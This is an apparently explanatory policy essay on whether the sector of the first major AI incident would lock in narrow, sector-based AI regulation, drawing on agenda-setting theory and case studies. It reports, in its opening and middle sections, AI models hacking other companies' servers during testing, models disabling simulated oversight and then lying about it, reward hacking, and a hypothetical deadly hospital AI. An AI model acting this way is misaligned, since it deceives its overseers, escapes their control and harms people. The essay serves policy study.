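# How the sector of the first major AI incident could lock in the regulatory regime

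## What is the claim, and what must be known to judge it?

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. They can write rules for a field where people use it, such as medicine or road traffic, and leave enforcement to the authority that already oversees that field. Or they can write rules for AI models and the companies that build them, regardless of how people use the models. Which approach a country adopts may depend less on the merits of each than on the sector where the first major AI incident happens.

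The claim is that the sector where AI first does conspicuous damage could determine how a country regulates AI for a long time afterwards. On this argument, the authority responsible for that sector would respond first and describe the incident in its usual terms, as a matter of road safety, patient safety or orderly markets. Its rules and its description would then outlive the incident. But some of the dangers of AI come from the models, and the same model can be used in hospitals, banks and cars, so rules about roads would not address those dangers.

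The question stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during internal testing. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". By November, there were news reports that models from Google and Meta had also hacked other companies (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

### The four links

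Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. A major incident opens a chance for new policy.
2. The sector in which it happens decides which authority acts and how people describe the problem.
3. That first response lasts.
4. What lasts misses the risks of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims or uses means that nobody intended.

The claim fails if any of its four links fails. Someone who gives each link a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, is giving the whole claim about a 24 percent chance. At 90 percent per link, the total is about 66 percent. A reader can therefore find every step plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely.

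The claim would be false if incidents changed nothing, or if legislatures readily revised their first responses. Only the second would be good news for people who worry about alignment.

The first link in the claim is that an incident creates a chance to regulate. Political scientists call an event a focusing event if it is sudden, harmful and visible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Such an event may open a policy window, a short period in which attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide. To judge this link, we need to know how often harmful events lead to new rules, and how those events differ from the ones that don't.

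People who work on AI safety use the term "warning shot", which partly overlaps with "focusing event". The essay *Preparing for a Warning Shot* defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", so whether an event qualifies depends on what it reveals about AI. A hospital chatbot that killed a patient through a plain factual error would be a focusing event but would reveal little about misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes laboratory tests in which models switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. Those tests displayed misalignment but did not become a focusing event, because hardly anyone outside the field noticed them. The claim is about focusing events, and part of the concern behind it is that the event that gets attention may not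 represent the danger well.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an "incident" and finds that they disagree. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes events that nearly caused harm. The European Union's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, counts a model's loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The legal definitions determine what companies must report to officials, but not what becomes a political event, which is what the claim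 is about.

To judge how an incident's sector affects the response, we need to distinguish the sector from the policy venue. The sector is the field where the harm occurs. A policy venue is an institution with authority to decide on an issue, such as an agency, a court, a committee or a state legislature. If a model recommends a lethal dose in a hospital, the sector is medicine, but the venue might be the medical device regulator, the court that hears the family's lawsuit, or a congressional committee whose members have wanted an AI bill for years. Each would probably give the event a different policy image, meaning a different prevailing description of the problem, its cause and who should fix it. The device regulator would see an unsafe product, the court perhaps a negligent hospital, and the committee a reckless AI company.

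The claim requires the sector to predict the venue and the image fairly well. If presidents and national legislatures pick up AI incidents wherever they occur, the sector of the first one matters much less. The proper test is whether the same failure of the same model would lead to a different kind of rule in a different sector. *On Using Crises to Shift Political Will for AI* imagines the July break-in with a hospital, an airport or a government agency as the victim. It predicts stronger demands for transparency, incident reporting and liability at AI labs, which are general rules, so the thought experiment does not support the claim. On that account, the sector affects how strongly people demand action, but this leaves open whether it also affects the kind of rule they demand.

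Lock-in is a state in which an early choice persists because switching has become difficult, even if another choice would serve better. Political scientists study it under the heading of path dependence. Showing that the first response lasted is therefore not enough to support the claim. A rule that survives because it works is no evidence of lock-in, and a narrow rule can stay on the books for fifty years without blocking a general law that is later passed alongside it. The first response has to use up something the general law would have needed, such as attention, legislative time or the sense that the problem is still open. This requirement is easy to overlook when reading history, because old statutes are easier to find than laws that nobody passed.

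That leaves the question of what the surviving rules would miss, and it depends on how these models come to misbehave.

### Models and misalignment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks, whereas a narrow system does one thing or a few similar things, such as playing chess. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train them by running huge amounts of data through a network and adjusting the strength of its connections, the "weights", until the outputs fit the training objective, rather than by writing out the behaviour they want as instructions. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, and many others build products on their models. A hospital's note-taking tool and a bank's customer assistant may well run on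 the same model, in which case both have any unwanted tendency that training left in it.

Developers cannot fully predict what tendencies an AI system will acquire in training, so it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. The *Report* recounts a simple case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they tested it in levels with the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored the coin and competently made its way to the old spot. The researchers had meant it to get the coin, but it had learned to reach a location. Its performance could not have revealed this while the coin stayed in the same place.

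Reward hacking is a closely related problem in which a model earns a high score in training or testing by an unintended route instead of doing the task. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model assigned to prevent sorting errors in a list. The model deleted the list, which left no errors because an empty list can't contain any.

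Neither example is specific to a sector, which is central to the argument about what sector rules would miss. A model with the list-deleting habit, if asked to reduce a hospital's waiting times, might close the files of patients who are still waiting. At a trading firm, the same model might book losses in an account that the risk report leaves out. A health regulator would find the first problem and a financial regulator the second. Each could write a sensible rule about files or accounts, but neither would have much reason to ask how the developer trained the model.

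But the sector still matters, because it affects how much damage a misaligned model can do. The worst case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. (The *Report* uses the term only for more serious cases, where nobody has a clear path to regaining control.) The *Report* lists three features of a model's surroundings that affect this risk: how critical the systems around it are, what resources and channels it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A hospital or bank regulator could limit all three without knowing anything about training. Judging the last link therefore requires knowing how much of the risk such limits remove, and how much of the rest only the developer can deal with.

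Ordinary sector regulators do not oversee the developer's own premises. Internal deployment is a developer's own use or testing of a model that the public cannot access. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Peter Wallich, a policy expert formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, as saying that most existing AI regulation does not cover it. Internally deployed models are also the strongest. CNAS put them two months ahead of public models in early 2026 and reported that the US government had no oversight of their capabilities. Even a well-drafted rule about hospitals or roads would not cover a model that misbehaves before it leaves the company.

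### Sector rules and general rules

Sector regulation governs AI in one field of use, and that field's regulator enforces it. General AI regulation applies to AI models or their developers, whatever the field of use. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts American efforts into three groups: rules on the technology, rules on its use across sectors, and rules on its use within a sector. President Biden's 2023 executive order belonged to the first group. It required developers to report to the government on certain models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Examples of the third group include bills in Congress that deal only with AI in elections or only with AI in financial crime.

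The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that never became law, falls in between. It would have made large companies assess the effects of automated decisions about matters such as people's housing, jobs and health care, whatever software produced them. That is about as broad as a rule on use can be, but it would probably have required nothing of a developer testing an unreleased model, because such a test decides nothing about any consumer. A law can therefore cover every sector without covering model development, where misalignment starts.

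The common terms "horizontal" and "vertical" draw a different distinction. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023), a horizontal approach uses one comprehensive regulation to cover the many effects of AI, as in the European Union, while a vertical approach uses separate regulations for specific types of algorithm and capability, as in China. The Chinese rules are therefore narrow by technology rather than by sector. The first response to an AI incident could also be too narrow in this way, for instance if a chatbot did the harm and the legislature passed a law about chatbots.

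Countries also start with different laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, the UK had no general AI statute in mid-2025 and relied on each sector's existing law, while the US Congress had enacted no broad AI law and the states were writing their own. The European Union already had its AI Act. A claim about what the first incident locks in may therefore be true in only some of these places.

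### Who would accept the claim, and who would not

People who disagree about the claim mostly disagree about different parts of it.

People who fear that the first laws will be narrow would accept every step in the chain. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* describes the mechanism using the example of armed police robots, where people could blame the manufacturers and police departments but not the upstream AI development.

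Those who think incidents rarely change anything would reject the first step of the claim. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) takes this view, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from a game-theoretic model that a warning shot alone would not slow a race between AI developers.

People who favor regulating AI sector by sector would consider the outcome that the claim warns of roughly the right policy. The White House took this position in its non-binding legislative framework of March 2026. It asked Congress to work through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise", as quoted by PYMNTS, and to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI.

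Finally, some think that general AI laws, such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, already prevent lock-in. They argue that rules for frontier developers will already exist when the first major incident happens, and that lawmakers will probably respond by amending them.

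## When does an incident change policy?

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the standard account of why a few problems lead to new laws while most do not. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government in the late 1970s, mainly about health and transport. He found that officials noticed problems, experts worked out options, and politicians picked among them largely independently of one another, at different speeds and often not in that textbook order.

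### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon called these activities "streams". The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials have time for only a few, and their choice has little to do with how much harm each one does. A worsening statistic, complaints about an existing programme or a sudden disaster can push a problem up the list. But a disaster is rarely enough on its own. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), even a major event may not hold attention for long unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds".

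The policy stream consists of proposals. Congressional staff, civil servants, academics and lobbyists try out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills. Other specialists object, and the proposers come back with a milder or cheaper version. Kingdon calls this "softening". The proposals that survive are those that specialists think would work without costing too much, and that the public and elected politicians might accept. The process usually takes years.

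The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. A new government may support a policy the old one refused, even though the problem has not changed.

A policy window opens when the three streams come together, and somebody then has to connect them. Suppose a bank's AI agent empties several thousand accounts. A senator who has spent three years on a bill requiring AI developers to report incidents can present it as the answer, even though she drafted it for another purpose. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. If she has no bill, or if the committee chair dislikes it, the thefts will probably lead to little more than angry hearings.

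The bill has to exist before the thefts because attention shifts much faster than a bill can be drafted. Here Kingdon drew on Cohen, March and Olsen's 1972 "garbage can" model, which describes organisations as containing, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may grow only once policymakers know that a solution is available. So the proposals already in circulation affect which problem people see in an event, as well as what they do about it. That complicates the claim that the sector of the first AI incident determines the response, since the law that follows may have been drafted years earlier.

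Most policy windows close before anyone uses them, and Kingdon gave several reasons. Those involved may try to get something passed, fail, and decide not to spend more effort on it. The event may drop out of the news, or the official who cared about it may leave. Sometimes nobody has a proposal to offer. A window can also close because people believe they have dealt with the problem, and this reason matters most for lock-in. A legislature that has just passed a law on AI agents in banking may feel that it has dealt with AI as a whole.

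Kingdon's model is popular but hard to prove wrong. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge the criticism that researchers define and measure its concepts inconsistently. If a law passes after a disaster, a historian can always say that a window had opened, and if no law passes, that one of the streams was missing. The model is a good list of things to look for, but to learn how often events change policy, and which ones do, researchers have to define the events in advance and count what follows.

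### Which disasters moved Congress

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, did this for several kinds of disaster. His article "Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting" (1998) defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that everyone learns of at once and that harms mainly one area or one community of interest. The event need not have done much harm yet, if people can reasonably see it as revealing that greater harm is possible in future.

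For AI, the most demanding requirement could be that policymakers and the public learn of the event at the same time. If an industry or an agency knows about a failure weeks before everyone else, it has time to prepare an explanation. When everyone finds out at once, the groups that want change have an advantage they normally lack. AI developers hold the logs of what their models did, so they will often know first. A serious failure that a company discovers internally and describes in a blog post a month later might not be a focusing event.

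In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He used news coverage and records of congressional hearings to track whether a subject rose on the agenda after an event, who testified, and what they talked about. The results were quite different for the four types of disaster.

Earthquakes and hurricanes can both wreck a city, but earthquakes had a community of seismologists and engineers who wanted research and better building standards. They also had a federal programme, dating from 1977, to defend and extend, and after an earthquake they brought proposals to congressional hearings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and discussion after a hurricane was mostly about relief.

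Oil spills caused very visible damage, and environmental organisations campaigned against them. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for some 14 years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. This is a very clear example of Kingdon's model, because all the spill added was attention to proposals that already existed.

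When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, nuclear power already had organised supporters and opponents. The accident released a negligible amount of radiation and killed nobody at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. Opponents saw proof that reactors were dangerous, while supporters could point out that the containment had held. The accident did not settle the argument about nuclear power, but it led the regulator to tighten its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry to set up its own inspection body.

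In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland also asked whether policymakers had learned anything, meaning that they not only acted but also came to understand the problem differently. Sometimes they had. But even after the attacks of September 11, 2001, much of the new aviation security policy drew on ideas that had been around since earlier airline disasters. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a 2019 encyclopedia article by Birkland and Schwaeble, stresses that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

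AI resembles nuclear power more than it resembles the other three fields, because there are organised groups on both sides, the harm may be hard to see, and people will probably disagree about what an incident means. But the comparison covers only four fields in one country, and it can't easily separate the effect of an event from that of other things happening at the time.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

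The best evidence on cause and effect comes from gun policy. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) matches 169 mass shootings with every gun bill introduced in the 50 US state legislatures between 1990 and 2014, a total of 20,409 bills and 3,199 laws. It includes only shootings that killed at least four people, were unconnected with gangs or other crime, and were not mainly family killings.

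Where and when such shootings happen is close to random, so they work rather like an experiment. The researchers compared each affected state before and after a shooting with the other states over the same period. Their model for the expected number of bills $y$ in state $s$ and year $t$ is

$$\log E[y_{s,t}] = \alpha_s + \lambda_t + \delta_s t + \beta\,\mathrm{Shoot}_{s,t-1} + \gamma X_{s,t}$$

where $\alpha_s$ accounts for lasting differences between states, $\lambda_t$ for anything that affects the whole country in a given year, $\delta_s t$ for each state's own trend, and $X$ for conditions such as unemployment. What remains is $\beta$, the effect of a shooting in the previous year.

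A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills by about 15 percent, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state, even though mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 percent of gun deaths. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Shootings that got more coverage on the evening news were also followed by more bills, but the deadliest shootings got the most coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from that of the death toll.

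Bills are easy to introduce, however, and the results for laws are more surprising. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions more than doubled in the year after a shooting. The 2019 working paper puts the increase at 115 percent, and UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings* gives 120 percent for the version published in 2020. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws in either direction under Democratic legislatures, and no significant effect overall on laws that tightened restrictions.

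The results on whether laws loosened or tightened restrictions rest on only 37 percent of the laws, because the pairs of coders who classified them, without knowing what the study was about, often disagreed. Shootings that killed ten or more people seemed to lead to tighter laws under both parties, but that finding comes from 11 cases. The study also can't detect a nationwide response, because $\lambda_t$ absorbs it.

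A massacre could lead to looser gun laws because Republican legislators already had an argument for them, that armed teachers and bystanders could stop an attacker, and because their supporters were better organised. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. The looser laws did not reflect public feeling near the shootings. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings lowered the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened.

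The pattern also changed over time. After the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, gun-control supporters built a richer and better organised movement, and in 2020 the states passed 42 laws that tightened gun controls and 14 that loosened them, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Kingdon would have predicted this, although it was not a controlled comparison.

A major AI incident therefore seems fairly likely to make legislatures busier, but less likely to lead to regulation. After a large AI-driven cyberattack, a government more worried about falling behind China than about AI developers might well remove restrictions on AI used for defence, by the same logic as arming teachers after a school shooting.

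### The argument over AI warning shots

People who work on AI safety have also debated this, mostly without drawing on political science. Some expect, or even hope, that a limited disaster will persuade the public and governments to take the risk seriously. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, argues that it won't, because people who don't already understand the risk will learn nothing from a disaster.

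Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that controls intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad firmware update, and lawyers offer explanations that suit their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Elmore thinks a warning shot works only if people already know that this kind of event would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly, and see what to do next.

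Birkland's definition explains why the hospital case would fail. The deaths are harmful enough, but they don't become known as one event, and from the start the hospitals and the manufacturer know more than the public does. This makes the scenario convincing, but also less informative about an AI disaster that is obvious on the first day. Elmore's requirement of prior understanding is close to Kingdon's remark about the back of people's minds, but it is probably too strict when applied to the public. In Kingdon's model, the public mood has to be receptive, but only a fairly small number of officials and advocates have to understand the problem well enough to have a proposal ready.

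US policymakers did not have many AI proposals ready a few years ago. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 US government documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. The events and statistics in them were overwhelmingly about economic benefits or competition with other countries. Broad statements about ethics were common but often led to no specific proposal.

The writer Gwern, whom a commenter quotes beneath Elmore's essay, objects more radically that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He reasons that by definition nothing terrible happened, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug and carry on. This is a fair criticism of people who say they will worry once they see a warning shot. But near misses do sometimes change policy, as Three Mile Island did, and Birkland's definition allows for them. That accident came 12 days after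 the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. The public had recently seen a story that the accident fitted, which is a point in Elmore's favour.

Incidents lead to international agreements less easily than to domestic laws. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months. Fallout had crossed borders, and its source was beyond dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the Soviet Union as a member and could draft a treaty. The 2011 accident at Fukushima received the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 led to a treaty two years later, but scientists had warned of the danger in 1974, the UN's environment programme had done much of the diplomatic groundwork, and the chemical company DuPont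 had come to expect a profit from substitutes for the chemicals responsible. After COVID-19, whose origin is still in dispute, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and the United States stayed out of it.

These cases suggest five conditions that help an incident change policy: clear causes, harm that crosses borders, an existing institution, a usable proposal and governments whose interests align. The last two match Kingdon's policy and politics streams, and clear causes make it easier for everyone to see the same problem at once. The treaties add the need for an institution that rivals will both deal with. A handful of famous cases can't show which conditions are essential, but nearly all of them would be hard to meet after an AI incident today. Investigators may struggle to say whether a model, its user or an attacker caused the damage, and no AI body has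 the standing that the atomic agency had in 1986.

Others argue that policy can change without a disaster. Concern about AI has grown quickly during 2026 without one on the scale of Chernobyl, and job losses alone might create political will. Another argument is that most disasters happen to other people, so politicians can put off acting, but an AI catastrophe could kill the politicians too. Once they realise this, they should treat AI as they would an approaching war.

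Kingdon would agree that an election or a worrying trend can open a window without a disaster. No disaster prompted the EU to propose its AI Act in April 2021. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 doesn't meet Birkland's definition because it harmed nobody in any obvious way. It still led to changes in the Act and new AI safety institutes in several countries, though not to a binding international agreement.

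The argument from self-interest is less persuasive. Its supporters point to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But governments responded by racing to build them. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the terms.

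## How does the sector of an incident decide who responds and how the problem is described?

Most incidents have an obvious first responder. If a train derails, rail investigators go to the site because a statute requires them to, and they already have the staff and procedures. If an AI system helped cause the derailment, they would examine it as one component alongside the brakes and signals. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a theory in the early 1990s, most fully in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), that addresses whether the matter would stay with those investigators.

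### Images, venues and monopolies

A government can deal with thousands of issues at once only by leaving most of them to specialists, typically an agency, a few legislators and the interest groups that care about the subject. When a single interest dominates such a group, Baumgartner and Jones call the arrangement a policy monopoly. It depends on a venue whose rules keep outsiders away from decisions and on a policy image that outsiders accept. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes such images as part fact and part emotional appeal, usually connected to a value that most people share.

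The image of an issue is nearly always simpler than the issue itself. Smoking affects health, tax revenue, jobs and civil liberties, but governments attend to only one or two of these at a time. Cairney (2011) points out in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that governments support the tobacco industry when they see smoking mainly as an economic matter, and restrict smoking when they see it as a health matter. A government can move from one policy to the other without learning anything new about tobacco.

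Which institutions handle a problem and how people see it can each change the other. In the early twentieth century, the Department of Agriculture, the farm committees in Congress and the chemical industry controlled US pesticide policy, and they saw pesticides as a way to grow more food. In 1957 two large campaigns to eradicate insects failed badly. In 1959 the Food and Drug Administration banned the sale of a crop tainted with pesticide residue. The ban made pesticides a food safety issue, which gave health officials a reason to get involved, and their involvement drew more attention to health. By the late 1960s environmental groups had allies in Congress, the courts and state agencies, and enforcement had increased steeply.

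This is positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely. Most of the time negative feedback prevails, and the specialists absorb complaints with small adjustments. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, by Baumgartner and Jones, explains that the sudden switch happens because officials choose what to work on by considering how much a reform would achieve and how likely it is to succeed. A school shooting may not change anyone's opinion of gun control, but everyone can see that everyone else has noticed it, so reform looks more likely to succeed and more people start working on it. The result is long periods of calm and short bursts of change, which Baumgartner and Jones call "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology.

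US federal budgets from 1947 to 2003 fit this pattern. Cairney reports that the great majority of roughly 3,300 yearly changes in spending categories were very small, but 75 were increases of more than 160 percent. A normal distribution would have produced only about 15 to 20 extreme changes. Researchers have found the same pattern in six other countries. But wars and recessions can also make budgets jump, so these figures are better evidence that bursts occur than that images and venues explain them.

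The theory fits poorly with the claim about AI, because specialists have most control over an issue when it gets little public attention. A minor AI failure in a hospital would probably stay with the medical device regulator, but presidents and legislative leaders tend to take over a disaster that leads the news for weeks. The sector should therefore matter least in a major incident, the kind the claim is about, unless something else ties the response to that sector.

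### Nuclear power in the United States

Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is civilian nuclear power. After the Second World War, Congress put a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of atomic energy. The agency came to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. A single committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the agency. Committees in Congress usually compete for control of a subject, but this one had almost no rivals and could send bills directly to the floor. An analysis quoted by Power Magazine, a trade publication, compares the committee to "almost a unicameral legislature within the bicameral Congress".

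The public image of nuclear power was just as favourable. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall in their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, that in 1955 Americans expected electricity "too cheap to meter". Supporters also promised jobs, cleaner air and less dependence on imported oil. Once the public had accepted these promises, it lost interest and left the details to experts.

In the late 1960s some nuclear scientists began to voice doubts about safety. Local activists and environmental groups took these doubts to public licensing hearings, which drew press coverage. A 1969 environmental law let opponents sue, and the courts applied it even to licences the commission had already granted. State and local governments used planning laws to delay construction. By the 1970s, negative articles were starting to outnumber positive ones. Congress split up the commission, dissolved the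 Joint Committee and let several other committees take over its work. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, call this kind of breakdown "subsystem collapse".

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 came after nearly all of this. Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, count 231 reactor orders up to 1974, 15 more by 1977, and none after that. The monopoly had already collapsed, and opponents had spent a decade building the image that the accident confirmed. An account that began in 1979 would greatly overstate the accident's role.

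High construction costs and weak demand for electricity also hurt the industry, and they could explain the missing orders even if images had no effect. Delmas and Heiman reply that politics caused part of the cost. A reactor took 4 to 16 years to build and could not be used for anything else, so investors were very sensitive to lawsuits and to rule changes during construction.

Their model also shows why adding a venue matters. Put nuclear policies on a line, with higher values for stricter ones. Congress prefers the point $C$, but overruling others takes effort, so it tolerates any policy within a distance $w$ of $C$. A court that would like a stricter policy, $J$, can then obtain

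$$x = \min(J,\ C + w).$$

After about 1971, public opinion raised $C$, and disagreement within Congress increased $w$. A court that already preferred rules beyond the old limit could now impose stricter ones. The courts had also become more sympathetic to opponents, which raised $J$.

France also had strong anti-nuclear groups, but the president and the ministries set policy, party discipline kept parliament from challenging it, and the courts gave opponents no way to intervene. France cancelled only two plants and came to generate more than 75 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. The contrast suggests that a new image changes little unless some institution with authority adopts it, though two countries are too few to be sure.

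For AI, the timing is the most useful part of the case. The nuclear monopoly grew out of enthusiasm decades before the first famous accident, so the accident did not determine who would be in charge. The commission specialised in regulating a single technology, but officials still saw mainly one side of the issue for twenty years.

### Who gets the blame

"Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (1989), by the political scientist Deborah Stone, offers one reason the sector might matter even in a major incident. Stone argues that a bad condition becomes a political problem when people can attribute it to somebody's actions. The type of causal story depends on whether anyone acted deliberately and whether they wanted the result. If neither is true, the harm was an accident, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives hurricanes and floods as examples. If both are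 true, the harm was intentional. Stone calls the cause inadvertent when people act deliberately but do not foresee or want the harm, which includes carelessness. Stone calls it mechanical when people achieve what they want through a machine or through others who simply carry out instructions.

Stone adds that some harms come from complex systems that nobody controls as a whole. Politically, this explanation works much like calling the harm an accident, because it leaves no obvious person to punish.

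Suppose an AI agent runs a city's waterworks and adds enough chlorine to put several hundred people in hospital. Different descriptions of the incident would lead to different policies.

| Story | Who is to blame | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A storm damaged a sensor | Nobody | Help for the victims |
| Foreign hackers took over the agent | The hackers | Sanctions and better cyber defences |
| The utility left the agent unsupervised overnight | The utility | Staffing rules for waterworks |
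| The developer ignored worrying test results | The developer | Testing or liability rules for AI models |
| Every part worked as designed, but the combination failed | Nobody in particular | An inquiry, perhaps a redesign |

Only one of these remedies applies to AI models in general, and several of the stories could be true at once. Water inspectors would know how to check dosing records and night rotas. They would know much less about how to check whether training had given the agent an unwanted tendency, so they might well settle on the cause they could test for. This could be the strongest way the sector shapes the response, because it can happen even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

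Misalignment also fits Stone's categories badly. It resembles mechanical cause in that people trained a machine to do something for them, but the machine did something else. The nearest alternative is negligence by the developer, but if the developer had followed normal industry practice, many people would probably call the poisoning an accident.

The accepted causal story can change. Cairney, drawing on Stone, describes how people came to blame workplace injuries on employers rather than careless workers, and policy changed accordingly. A causal story can also give somebody the authority to fix the problem. The water regulator looks like the right body if the poisoning was a failure of water management, but if it was a failure of AI training, people may start asking why no regulator of AI developers exists.

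A small AI incident shows how much the description of a problem can matter. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two tall images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's software cropped both to show McConnell. Thousands of people shared the test or made their own, and Twitter dropped the algorithm. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, argues that the posts were effective partly because they blamed the algorithm itself, rather than the more complicated arrangement of people and technology around it. No regulator had to act, because the posts blamed something Twitter could easily remove by itself.

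### Precedent and closeness

Even when Congress takes over an issue, it sends most of the work to committees. In *Turf Wars* (1997), the political scientist David King studied how committees acquire their subjects. The written rules of the House of Representatives cannot cover every new topic. When a bill doesn't fit them, the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises sending it to the committee whose existing work is closest. That referral becomes a precedent, and similar bills go to the same committee. King compares the result to common law, which judges build up case by case. When the House rewrites its rules, it often just writes down existing precedents.

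If the first serious AI bill follows a car crash, it will probably go to the House committee that handles vehicle safety. A bill prompted by a trading failure would go to the committee that handles financial markets. The committee's staff then learn the subject, lobbyists get to know them, and the committee has a claim to the next bill. Ambitious members can influence where a bill is referred by how they word it.

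But a precedent set by a bill on AI in cars covers only similar bills, and a bill on how developers train models might not be similar enough. Since 1975 the House has also been able to refer one bill to several committees, which makes it harder for any one committee to keep a subject to itself. Referral precedents do have an effect, but it is probably too weak to keep AI in one committee if others want it.

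"The Logic of Policy Change after Crisis" (2010), by Daniel Nohrstedt and Christopher Weible, is about which fields change after a crisis. They distinguish a field's geographic closeness to the crisis from its policy closeness, meaning how far the crisis involves the same laws, technology and expertise as the field. Specialists in a field that is close in both ways will find it hard to dismiss the crisis as somebody else's problem, and their critics can use it against them.

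Sweden shows that a crisis in the same policy field can create pressure for change even when it happens far away, though it doesn't guarantee that the change will last. After the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, Sweden's political parties agreed to hold a referendum on nuclear power, which took place in March 1980. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was geographically closer and dropped fallout on Sweden. In 1988 parliament decided to start closing reactors in the mid-1990s, but in 1991 parties agreed to abandon those dates.

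The waterworks poisoning would be directly relevant to water regulation. How relevant it was to the regulation of AI models would depend on what people knew. If journalists found the same model running in hospitals and power stations, the poisoning would seem relevant to those fields too. AI differs in this way from most industrial equipment, since a defective chlorine pump has little relevance to hospitals.

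### Rival claims on one event

However, people who expect to lose in the venue they are given often look for another, which Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping. American anti-tobacco campaigners could expect little from the farm committees, which oversaw tobacco policy for decades, but they made progress through health committees, lawsuits, and states such as California and New York. Cairney notes that venue shopping is often trial and error, and that few problems belong naturally to any one institution.

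Officials also look for issues to take charge of. After the poisoning, the water regulator, the cybersecurity agency, a state attorney general and several congressional committees could all plausibly claim jurisdiction over the event. Each would gain attention and perhaps money from being in charge. If enough of them try, the sector of the incident determines only which of them speaks first.

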